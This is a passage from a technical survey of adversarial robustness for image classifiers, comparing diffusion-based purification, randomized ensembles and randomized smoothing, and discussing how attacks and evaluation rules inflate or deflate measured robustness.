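The saved images take up little space, so the attack needs roughly the memory of a single step, but it takes about twice as long. In a test on the energy-based purifier, the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps, while MEFA completed all 1,500. Li and Kassis and their colleagues had used the same basic technique, checkpointing. It is still slow. Du and colleagues needed nine days for one DiffPure experiment with 510 images.

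The main results are as follows. The budget of 4/255 applies to ImageNet and the others to CIFAR-10.

| Test | Defense | Gradient | Budget | EOT draws per step | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | Adjoint | 8/255 | 20 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Shorter process | 8/255 | 20 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffPure | DiffAttack | 8/255 | Several | 46.9% |
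| Li and colleagues | DiffPure, larger classifier | Full | 8/255 | 20 | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure | Full | 8/255 | 20 | 42.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | Adjoint | 4/255 | 20 | 40.9% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure | Full | 4/255 | 20 | 22.0% |
| Du and colleagues | Energy-based, smooth version | BPDA | 8/255 | 20 | 49.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Energy-based, smooth version | Full | 8/255 | 20 | 6.1% |

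Most of the CIFAR-10 tests used about 500 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. This makes the estimates for DiffPure since 2023 hard to tell apart. Du and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, but the drop from 40.9 percent is too large to be due to chance alone.

The 6.1 percent for the energy-based defense comes from a modified purifier. Differentiating one step of the original gives

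$$\frac{\partial X_{k+1}}{\partial X_k}=I-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2U(X_k)$$

where *I* is the identity, meaning that a change passes through as it is. The original network consists of straight-line pieces, so its second derivative ∇²*U* is zero almost everywhere and only *I* remains. The exact gradient is then the same as BPDA's crude guess. Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with smooth curves, and the full gradient became far more effective than BPDA. The original still scored 53.5 percent when they re-evaluated it. That figure probably reflects gradient masking, and a tester could check by trying adversarial examples from the smooth version on the original.

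### When an attack looks stronger than it is

Although weak gradients make a defense look stronger than it is, randomness can have the opposite effect, as Hill and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Suppose the system labels an altered image correctly 98 percent of the time. If the attack program checks the label once after each of 100 steps, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one label will be wrong. A program that counts any wrong label as a success will usually report that the attack worked, although the attack has hardly affected the system's accuracy on that image.

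Du and colleagues avoid this by separating the attack from the measurement. The attack runs to the end and saves its final or highest-loss image. A second program then purifies the saved image 50 times with new noise, averages the classifier's scores and checks the answer. For the energy-based defense, this second step takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. Repeating the purification also gives steadier results. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48 to 58 percent with one purification and from 55 to 58 percent with 50.

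They then ran DiffAttack on their own 510 images and measured its adversarial examples in the same way:

| Defense and attack | First reported | Measured with 1 purification | Measured with 50 purifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 46.9% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| DDPM purifier, DiffAttack | 54.7% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| DiffPure, MEFA | – | 45.7% | 42.8% |
| DDPM purifier, MEFA | – | 40.2% | 35.3% |

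With 50 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy under DiffAttack was almost 15 points higher than first reported. Part of that increase comes from averaging 50 purifications, which is a different defense from purifying once. With one purification, which is the fairer comparison, the gap is about nine points. Chance may explain some of this gap, because DiffAttack's published accuracies under attack are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test on about 128 images and a margin of error of nearly nine points. But the DDPM result was higher too, by ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain both.

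Averaging raised accuracy under DiffAttack and lowered it under MEFA because the averaged prediction usually matches the most common answer across purifications. An adversarial example that works on 30 percent of purifications will usually fail against the average, while one that works on 70 percent will usually succeed. The many borderline examples from DiffAttack therefore stopped working, and MEFA's became more reliable.

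DiffAttack's original figure for DiffPure was thus close to MEFA's 42.8 percent partly by accident. Its adversarial examples were too weak and it counted successes too generously, and the two errors partly canceled out. The adjoint method looked even weaker when Du and colleagues re-measured it on a small set of images. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy only from 93 to 92 percent when they averaged 50 purifications.

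### The case for purification now

The boldest recent claim comes from *TARO* (2026), which repeatedly adjusts the image using a diffusion model. Under DiffBreak's smooth-change attack with 20 draws, the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0 percent, while TARO remained substantially more robust. TARO also withstood examples made against that version of DiffPure. DiffPure's early results also looked strong until better attacks appeared, so TARO still needs independent testing.

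Two other new purifiers have been tested against full-gradient attacks. *NADD* (2026) uses 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients, and averages over 20 draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also uses full gradients but attacks with AutoAttack, to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. It cites evidence, however, that PGD with EOT is the stronger attack on diffusion purifiers.

The evidence is firmer for a smaller claim, that ADBM, the defense Li and colleagues propose, improves on DiffPure. ADBM trains the diffusion model specifically to turn noisy adversarial images back into clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it was on average 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure against their PGD attack, which used full gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

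Neither result makes purification the better choice against an attack the defender can anticipate. In Lee and Kim's tests at a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 66.0 percent accuracy, compared with 46.8 percent for DiffPure and 55.8 percent for their own improved purifier. Putting DiffPure in front of another adversarially trained network lowered that network's accuracy from 69.0 to 58.2 percent. Nie and colleagues had found that the same kind of combination helped, but they relied on AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

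The case for purification is stronger when the defender does not know what kind of change to expect. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a network adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel. When the attacker limited the total change to the image, that network kept 19.2 percent accuracy and DiffPure kept 70.9 percent. When the attacker slightly warped the image, the network kept 4.8 percent and DiffPure 55.0 percent. The weak gradients probably inflated DiffPure's scores, but Li and colleagues, using their stronger attack, also found ADBM much more robust than adversarial training against kinds of change that the training had not covered.

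## Can randomness ever give real robustness?

Randomness can give real robustness, but each theorem supporting this depends on particular conditions. A random classifier can be more robust than every deterministic classifier in a limited set, and with three or more classes it is sometimes more robust than any possible deterministic classifier. Randomized smoothing gives the strongest guarantee, though only for very small changes to an image. It averages over so many noisy copies of the image that its answer hardly depends on chance.

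### An attacker who pays for each attack

Pinot and colleagues introduced boosted adversarial training in 2020. To support it, they proved that in tasks with two classes, for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better under attack. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability *q* and otherwise uses a second classifier, chosen as the best reply to the strongest attack on the first.

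The theorem assumes an unusual attacker, who knows both classifiers and *q*, stays within a perturbation budget and tries to maximize

$$(\text{share of inputs misclassified})-\lambda\,(\text{share of inputs altered})$$

Here *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the penalty for altering an input. It represents the computation required or the risk of detection. In another version of the theorem, the penalty depends on the size of the change.

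Suppose *λ* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.8. Fooling a deterministic classifier on one input gains the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Against the mixture, a change that fools only the original classifier gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A change that fools only the second classifier gains 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to make it, however fragile that classifier is. The theorem requires *q* to be larger than both *λ* and 1 − *λ*, which guarantees that fooling only the second classifier is always a net loss. A deterministic classifier cannot discourage attacks in this way, because a given change either always fools it or never does.

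Pinot and colleagues also give an example in which the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs. The attacker pushes every input toward the decision boundary, even those that cannot cross it, and the defender can do no better than keep the original classifier. The researchers consider such an attacker highly unrealistic. But ordinary robustness tests limit the size of each change without penalizing it, and the ARC attack faced no penalty when it defeated boosted adversarial training.

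### Mixing the models a defender has

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped the penalty and let both sides randomize. They proved that the lowest error the defender can guarantee is the same whether the attacker moves before or after seeing the defender's probabilities. A defender who has chosen the best probabilities therefore loses nothing by publishing them.

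Their example has three points on a line. Half the data lie at 0 and are negative. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at +1, and both groups are positive. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels points left of −½ as positive and one that labels points right of +½ as positive.

Either classifier alone misclassifies every point under attack. Against the left-hand one, the attacker moves the point at 0 to −1 and the point at −1 to 0, and the classifier gets the point at +1 wrong even without an attack. If the defender picks a classifier by coin toss, the attacker can still get the positive points misclassified every time by moving them to 0. But the attacker can move the point at 0 in only one direction, and each direction fools only one of the two classifiers, so the error falls from 100 to 75 percent. The attacker should choose that direction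 by coin toss too, because a defender who knew that the point always moved right would use only the left-hand classifier.

Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little more than one percentage point, but training took about four times as long for two networks as for one, and twelve times as long for four. These tests predate ARC and used a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, so even that small gain is uncertain.

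Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mixture gains:

$$R(\text{mixture})=\text{average }R(\text{member})-\text{average gap}$$

*R* is the error under attack. The gap for one input is the total probability of all the models the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total probability of the models that a single change can fool at once. The researchers call this the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. With two models, it leads to the condition that Dbouk and Shanbhag found. The mixture beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the members' average error minus the best member's error.

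In one example, the defender must separate four points with a straight line, and the best line has an error of 1/3 under attack. An equal mixture of two such lines has an error of 1/4. The difference of 1/12 comes from a single point that holds one sixth of the data. The attacker can push this point across either line but not both at once, so its error falls from 1 against either line alone to 1/2 against the mixture.

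A more extreme example has one data point and infinitely many linear classifiers, whose boundaries all lie exactly as far from the point as the attacker can move it. The attacker can fool any one classifier, so each has an error of 100 percent under attack. But each possible change to the point fools at most one classifier, and the chance of drawing that classifier is zero, so the mixture's error is zero.

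### A deterministic rival when there are two classes

The same 2023 paper also proves a result that favors deterministic classifiers. Take any random classifier for a two-class task, and let *h(x)* be the probability that it answers "yes" to input *x*. Now build a deterministic classifier *h_c* that answers "yes" whenever *h(x)* is above a fixed cutoff *c*. For randomized ensembles, and for classifiers that add ordinary continuous noise, the errors under attack satisfy

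$$R(h)=\int_0^1R(h_c)\,dc\ \ge\ \inf_c R(h_c)$$

The random classifier's error is the average of the errors at all possible cutoffs, so some cutoff does at least as well as the random classifier.

In the three-point example, the coin toss gives "positive" a probability of ½ in the two outer regions and zero in the middle. With a cutoff below ½, the deterministic classifier outputs "positive" in both outer regions and has an error of 100 percent. With a higher cutoff, it always outputs "negative" and has an error of 50 percent. The mixture's error is the average of the two, 75 percent. The classifier that always outputs "negative" therefore has a lower error than the mixture here, although it is useless in practice because it ignores its input.

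The deterministic alternative to a randomized ensemble is a weighted vote of the same models. If the *M* models are equally likely, there are only *M* different votes to compare. A vote takes more computation than a random draw. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, the deterministic alternative is a form of randomized smoothing.

This result is compatible with the 2021 example, because the better classifier was not in the defender's set. If the set already contains every such combination of its members, mixing adds nothing. It is also compatible with the 2020 theorem, because the attacker here faces no penalty and will attack even when the chance of success is small.

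### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five equally likely points arranged in a ring. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a region around it, and each region overlaps those of the two neighboring points, which belong to other classes. An input in an overlap could have come from either of two points, and the classifier has no way to determine which.

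A deterministic classifier has to assign each overlap to one class. It protects a point only if it assigns both of that point's overlaps to the point's class, so it can't protect two neighbors, which share an overlap. At most two of the five points are safe, so the error is at least 60 percent. A random classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability in every overlap. It then classifies each point correctly half the time whatever the attacker does, so the error is 50 percent.

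In general, let *wᵢ* be point *i*'s share of the data and *qᵢ* the probability of a correct answer when the attacker does the most damage. The defender solves

$$\max_q\sum_i w_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1$$

for every group *e* of points from different classes whose regions share a common overlap. A deterministic classifier can use only 0 or 1 for each *qᵢ*, while a random one can use anything in between. With two classes, neighbors in a ring must alternate, so the ring has an even number of points. A deterministic classifier can then protect every other point, which is already half.

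The advantage can be much larger than ten percentage points. Suppose there are *K* points, each from its own class, and every two of their regions overlap but no three do. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a random one gets every point right half the time. The difference is ½ − 1/*K*, or 40 percentage points with ten classes. This arrangement is impossible under a per-pixel budget, because regions that all overlap in pairs must then share a common overlap. Rings are still possible under that budget, and larger networks of conflicts bring the advantage close to 50 percentage points.

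The examples compare as follows, with the error under attack in each column:

| Example | Best deterministic classifier in the set | Random mixture | Best deterministic classifier of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three points, two classes | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Four points, straight lines only | 33% | 25% | 25% or less |
| One point, infinitely many lines | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring of five points, three or more classes | 60% | 50% | 60% |

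The ring example may have little relevance to photographs. With a per-pixel budget of 8/255, two images conflict only if every color value differs by at most 16 levels, and pictures of different objects almost always differ by more than that somewhere. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that if no images in a collection conflict, the lowest possible error is zero with or without randomness. But nobody knows how to train a classifier that reaches zero, so for ordinary images the practical case for a random draw rests mainly on the limits of the models a defender can train. Experiments with real ensembles have found gains of only a few points.

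### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing also starts with noise, but it returns the most common answer instead of a random one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The system works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each.
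2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, preferably one trained on noisy images.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or abstain if the result is too close.

Let *p_A* be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the leading class, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. The winner of the vote cannot change if the attacker's change has an L2 size smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

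The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Since *p_B* is at most 1 − *p_A*, the system can use the simpler formula *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*).

The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with the votes. An attacker who changes the image by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*. The network that suffers most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to that movement. For this network, the leading class's probability falls to

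$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and it stays above one half as long as the change is smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*). Every other network with the same votes does at least as well. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works or how the attacker searches, so a better attack cannot overturn it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

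### How certain the certificate is

The system cannot compute *p_A* exactly, so it has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability. They set the bound so that a certificate would be wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time, which allows about ten wrong certificates in a test on 10,000 images.

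Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the lower bound is 90 percent. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Establishing that bound requires about 90.3 percent of the copies to agree if there are 100,000 copies, and 99 percent if there are only 100.

A larger sample also permits a larger radius, but the radius grows slowly. If all 100 copies agree, the bound is 93.3 percent and the radius is 0.75. If all 100,000 agree, the radius is 1.9, so a thousand times the work gives about two and a half times the radius.

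Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
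| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. With 100 copies, an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12 percent of images at *σ* = 0.25. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent.

### What the radius leaves unprotected

A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-sized image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and the square root of that number is 388. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers a change of 0.64/388 = 0.00165 per value, or about 0.4 of a gray level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The common ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius.

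Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images can tolerate stronger noise before the object becomes unrecognizable, and stronger noise allows a larger certified radius. But on ImageNet they could certify a radius of 3.0 for only 12 percent of images, and that radius is only half the size of the largest perturbation that a budget of 4/255 allows.

An adversarial patch is much farther outside the certified radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5 percent of the image and contains 7,500 color values. If the attacker changes each by half the full range, the L2 size of the change is 43, or 68 times the radius. Even changing one color value from 0 to 255 has an L2 size of 1.0, which exceeds the radius. The certificate also helps little against rotation, warping or lighting changes, which alter many pixels by large amounts.

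Other kinds of noise can certify robustness to other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that protect differently shaped regions, and several negative results about the method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes. It reports 81.0 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2 percent for the best earlier method in its comparison. But it calculates the effect of noise using a linear approximation of the network. Its certificate is weaker evidence than one that holds for any network, unless it also allows for the error in that approximation.

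Most recent work on L2 certificates puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy of the input in one step, so an ordinary pre-trained classifier can label it. DiffPure also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but smoothing adds a vote over the copies and a proof. The certificate still applies with the diffusion model added, because Cohen's theorem allows any function between the noise and the vote.

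The denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and returns an image unlike those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that causes the most harmful of these errors and train the classifier on the results. They report the best L2 certified accuracy so far on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adds several votes inside each noisy run. Going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. Both methods improve the network's answers on noisy images without changing the radius formula.

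### One noisy answer compared with a vote

A single noisy answer has a guarantee too, though a weaker one. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, studied classifiers that add Gaussian noise once and return whatever the network says. They proved that an attacker with an L2 budget of *a* can reduce accuracy by at most

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

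With *σ* and *a* both at 0.5, the loss is at most 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, their models had more than 82 percent clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45 percent at an L2 budget of 0.5. But a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of 1.74 across a CIFAR-10 image. At the same *σ*, the maximum loss is then 92 points, so the guarantee is consistent with EOT's success against noise-based defenses at that budget.

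The formula for the worst network shows how much the vote adds. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p_A* at 90 percent, the two systems compare as follows:

| L2 size of the change | One noisy answer, chance of being right | Vote over very many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Right |
| 0.32 | 74% | Right |
| 0.60 | 53% | Right |
| 0.80 | 38% | Wrong |

Both systems use the same network and the same noise. The attacker can steadily lower the chance that a single noisy answer is right, but the vote doesn't change until the leading class loses its majority. Inside the radius, the attack therefore has no effect on the vote. Outside it, the vote can do worse than a single noisy answer, which would still be right 38 percent of the time.

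If the number of copies is limited, an attacker can also exploit the rule for abstaining. At a change of 0.60, the leading class has only 53 percent of the votes, so the system would need about 2,600 copies to return an answer even half the time. With 100 copies, it would almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a clear margin.

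### Replacing fresh noise with a fixed sample

If the protection comes from averaging, the defender should be able to choose the random values once and keep them. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proved that this works when the sample is large enough. The defender takes *t* draws in advance, runs the classifier with each of them on every input, and returns the majority answer. The result is deterministic. The number of draws is

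$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|A|}{\delta}$$

where |*A*| is the number of altered versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, *η* is a safety margin and *δ* is a small probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the new classifier's error under attack is no more than *δ* plus the share of inputs on which the random classifier can be wrong with probability ½ − *η* or more.

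With *η* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, if an attacker can make the random classifier wrong 30 percent of the time on every input, the fixed vote has an error of at most 1 percent. If the attacker can make it wrong 45 percent of the time on every input, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The sample has to be large because the attacker may know the fixed draws and look for an input that defeats most of them. A modest sample would nearly always give the same majority as fresh noise for a single altered image, but the theorem requires this for every altered image at once. On CIFAR-10, with whole-number changes of up to 8 levels, each of the 3,072 color values can take 17 values, which gives 17³⁰⁷² possible images. The formula then requires about 87 million draws.

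In practice, far fewer may be enough. Ahmadi and colleagues tested a defense that gives a network's first layer random filters. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed set, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original defense. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 11 fixed sets of filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
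| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters did slightly better on every measure, so fresh randomness gave no visible advantage. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed version, because each of its 11 networks was trained for its own filters. The accuracies are probably too high for both defenses. AutoAttack did less damage than a one-step attack, which suggests it was not working properly against either.

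A defender who uses smoothing with only a few hundred noisy copies should still draw fresh noise for each input. Cohen's certificate assumes that the attacker chose the image without knowing the noise. If the defender reuses a small set of draws, the attacker could tailor an image to them, as in the attack on 21 fixed patterns of random resizing. The certificate also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, which a tampered generator would undermine.

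## How should robustness be scored when the same input can get different answers?

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same altered image, so its robust accuracy is the fraction of altered images it gets right. A randomized classifier may get the same image right on one draw and wrong on the next, so its score depends on how many times the tester tries each image and which mistakes count. The same system can score 90 percent under one rule and 35 percent under another, even when both rules sound reasonable.

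### Three scores for one system

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the system gets altered input *i* right on a new draw. With *n* inputs and *k* independent attempts on each, the main scores are

$$A=\frac1n\sum_i p_i,\qquad B_k=\frac1n\sum_i p_i^{\,k},\qquad C_k=\frac1n\sum_i(1-p_i)^k$$

*A* is the average accuracy over draws. *Bₖ* is the share of inputs that the system never gets wrong in *k* attempts, and *Cₖ* is the share that it gets wrong in all *k*. Athalye et al. used *C₁₀* in 2018, counting an attack as successful only if all ten answers were wrong. Wang et al. and Kassis et al. count an input as lost after a single wrong answer, the same rule that *Bₖ* uses.

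The average can hide a large difference between two systems:

| System | Average accuracy | Never wrong in 10 attempts | Wrong in all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs always right, the rest always wrong | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Every input right 90% of the time | 90% | 35% | Practically 0% |

Real defenses fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, its average accuracy was 91.0 percent, but it got only 76.6 percent of the images right in all ten attempts. If every image had carried the same risk of error, the ten-attempt score would have been 39 percent. Under their attack at a budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 42.5 percent and the ten-attempt score was 22.7 percent. A tester who reports a ten-attempt score under attack should compare it with the ten-attempt score on clean images, because nearly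 a quarter of the images failed at least once without an attack.

### Success as a game

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, defined success precisely by borrowing a device from cryptography, a game between an attacker and a classifier:

1. The attacker receives a set of labeled images, a perturbation budget, a number of submissions, and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model allows.
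2. The attacker may ask the classifier about any input.
3. The attacker submits an original image together with an altered version. Each original can be used only once.
4. The classifier labels the altered image once, with a new draw. The attacker scores a point if the label is the intended wrong one and the change is within the budget.
5. The attacker's success rate is the number of points divided by the number of submissions.

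The success rate is random, so two rounds with the same images can end differently. Its expected value is the average chance of producing the intended error, which is 1 − *A* if any error counts. The ban on reusing an original prevents the attacker from scoring repeatedly with trivial variations of one good example, but it also limits the score to a single pass, which does not account for repeated attempts.

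The version for untargeted attacks gives the attacker a point when the classifier's answer for the altered image differs from its answer for the original. This is a flaw because a randomized classifier can give different answers for the same image. In a two-class task where it is right 90 percent of the time, an attacker who changes nothing would score on 18 percent of submissions. Comparing the answer with the correct label would still give the attacker points for the classifier's ordinary errors, but not for correct answers that follow a mistake on the original.

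### Who gains from repetition

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs the model to make only one mistake. They call the effect of this repetition the "Nag Factor".

Their proof supposes that the system gets an input right with probability *p* and makes a new draw each time. The chance that it is right *k* times in a row is then *pᵏ*, which is never more than *p*. If the random seed, the number that determines all the system's random values, is fixed, the system gives the same answer every time. Its chance of being right, averaged over the possible seeds, therefore stays at *p* however often the attacker asks. Making new draws hurts the defender whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1.

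This holds only on average across seeds. If *p* is 90 percent, one seed in ten gets the input wrong every time. The proof also assumes that both versions receive the same input, but an attacker who knows the fixed seed can design an input for it. The proof therefore does not show which version is easier to attack.

Lucas and colleagues demonstrated the effect with randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the answers, divided them into groups and took the most common answer in each group as one prediction. With groups of 100, each image had 1,000 predictions, and its *p* was the share that were correct. The fixed-seed version used the same noise for every prediction, so its accuracy stayed level as the number of attempts grew. The random version's accuracy fell below that level at every group size they tried, including the 100 that Cohen's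 team had used.

The loss comes from borderline images. In a two-class task, if the network is right on 60 percent of an image's noisy copies, a vote over 100 copies is right about 97 percent of the time. Ten votes in a row, however, are all right only 76 percent of the time. If the network is right on 70 percent of copies, the vote is almost never wrong, and the attacker gains practically nothing by repeating the attempt.

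Repetition can also help the defender. Suppose a surveillance system looks at a camouflaged vehicle ten times and has a 30 percent chance of recognizing it on each draw. The vehicle escapes all ten looks only 2.8 percent of the time, whereas a fixed-seed system that misses it once will miss it on every identical image. *A Research Agenda* (2019) notes that an attacker who wants many mistakes cannot simply repeat the first input that worked. They have to estimate each input's error rate and decide whether to keep using a fairly good one or search for a better one. Repetition also increases false alarms, since a 1 percent chance per look becomes nearly 10 percent over ten looks.

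A robustness score should allow the attacker as many attempts as they would really have. Wang et al. and Kassis et al. check ten draws after each step of the attack, so an attack with 100 steps gets up to 1,000 chances to succeed by luck. This score fits an attacker who submits every intermediate image ten times, but it understates robustness against one who submits only the finished image.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids these lucky successes by using one fixed set of noise values for a whole series of attacks on an image. The result applies only to those values, so a tester still has to try the finished adversarial example on new ones, as Du's team did when they re-measured attacks on purifiers.

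### What a fixed seed reveals

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three random defenses need their randomness. They made a fixed version of each defense by resetting the seed before every prediction, then attacked the fixed and random versions with PGD, using each defense's published code. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote covered about five noisy copies of the input, although the fixed version loses its certificate. For a defense that refines noisy images with an energy-based model, the two versions had nearly identical robustness at four budgets.

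DiffPure was the exception. Under attack, it kept 67 percent accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83 percent with two alternating patterns, and 88 percent with three, the same as the original. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that a single pattern preserved 76 percent of the original's robustness (67 divided by 88), and conclude that randomness is unnecessary for robustness. But with a single pattern, errors rose from 12 to 33 percent of images, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

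The attack was also too weak to settle the question. It left the random version with 88 percent accuracy, close to what DiffPure scores without an attack, while Lee and Kim later reduced that accuracy to 46.8 percent with better gradients. The result for three patterns also suggests the attack was weak, because an attacker who knows all three can average their gradients exactly, yet this attack did no better against three patterns than against an unlimited number. The 21-point gap therefore mostly shows how much changing noise hampered one weak attack.

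In later experiments, the attacker knew the noise and tuned the attacks to it. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed all the noise during both the attack and the test. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on another diffusion purifier. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in both experiments and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Test | Noise unknown, no averaging | Noise unknown, EOT | Noise known |
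|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wei, CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| Liu and Wei, ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 60.3% | 47.3% | 16.8% |

Measured robustness depends on which noise the attacker knows. The standard version of DiffPure adds noise at the start and again at each cleaning step, although Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as its only random part. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 47.3 to 45.4 percent when the attacker knew only the starting noise, and to 35.3 percent when the attacker knew only the later noise.

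The two teams interpret the drop in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues credit the randomness, while Liu and Wei count only the 23.7 percent as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They found that a change tuned to one noise pattern left accuracy at 77.4 percent on another, and that the changes EOT found had little in common with the best change for any particular pattern.

The drop alone does not establish either interpretation. If no single change can fool both of two models, hiding which one is drawn halves the attacker's success rate, which is real protection without gradient masking. But EOT may also have missed changes that work on most noise patterns. Liu and colleagues looked for such a change by aiming one attack step at 128 known patterns together. That step raised the loss much less than a step aimed at a single pattern, but one step is too little to rule out a change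 that works on most patterns.

The two measurements are more useful as limits. An attacker who knows the noise can do at least as well as one who does not, so the purifier's true single-pass accuracy should lie between 16.8 and 47.3 percent. The lower figure is approximate because a better attack on the fixed version could reduce it.

Fixing the seed also helps testers because every altered image then has one definite answer. Lucas and colleagues used this to search for adversarial examples without gradients. They took a slice of one to six dimensions from the space around each image, tried points on a regular grid, and ran PGD in the same slice. On an undefended network, one PGD run found 92 percent of the images known to be vulnerable, and ten runs found all of them. Tramèr and colleagues had found gradient masking in the network with discontinuous activations in 2020. On that network,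 one PGD run found 63 percent of the vulnerable images, 20 runs found 91 percent, and the grid found 95 percent. When a grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

### Inputs and draws are separate samples

A test of a random defense samples twice, once when the tester chooses the images and again when the system makes its draws. Fifty draws on each of 100 images give 5,000 answers but not 5,000 independent test cases. If each image gets *m* draws, the variance of the measured average is

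$$\frac1n\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]\right)$$

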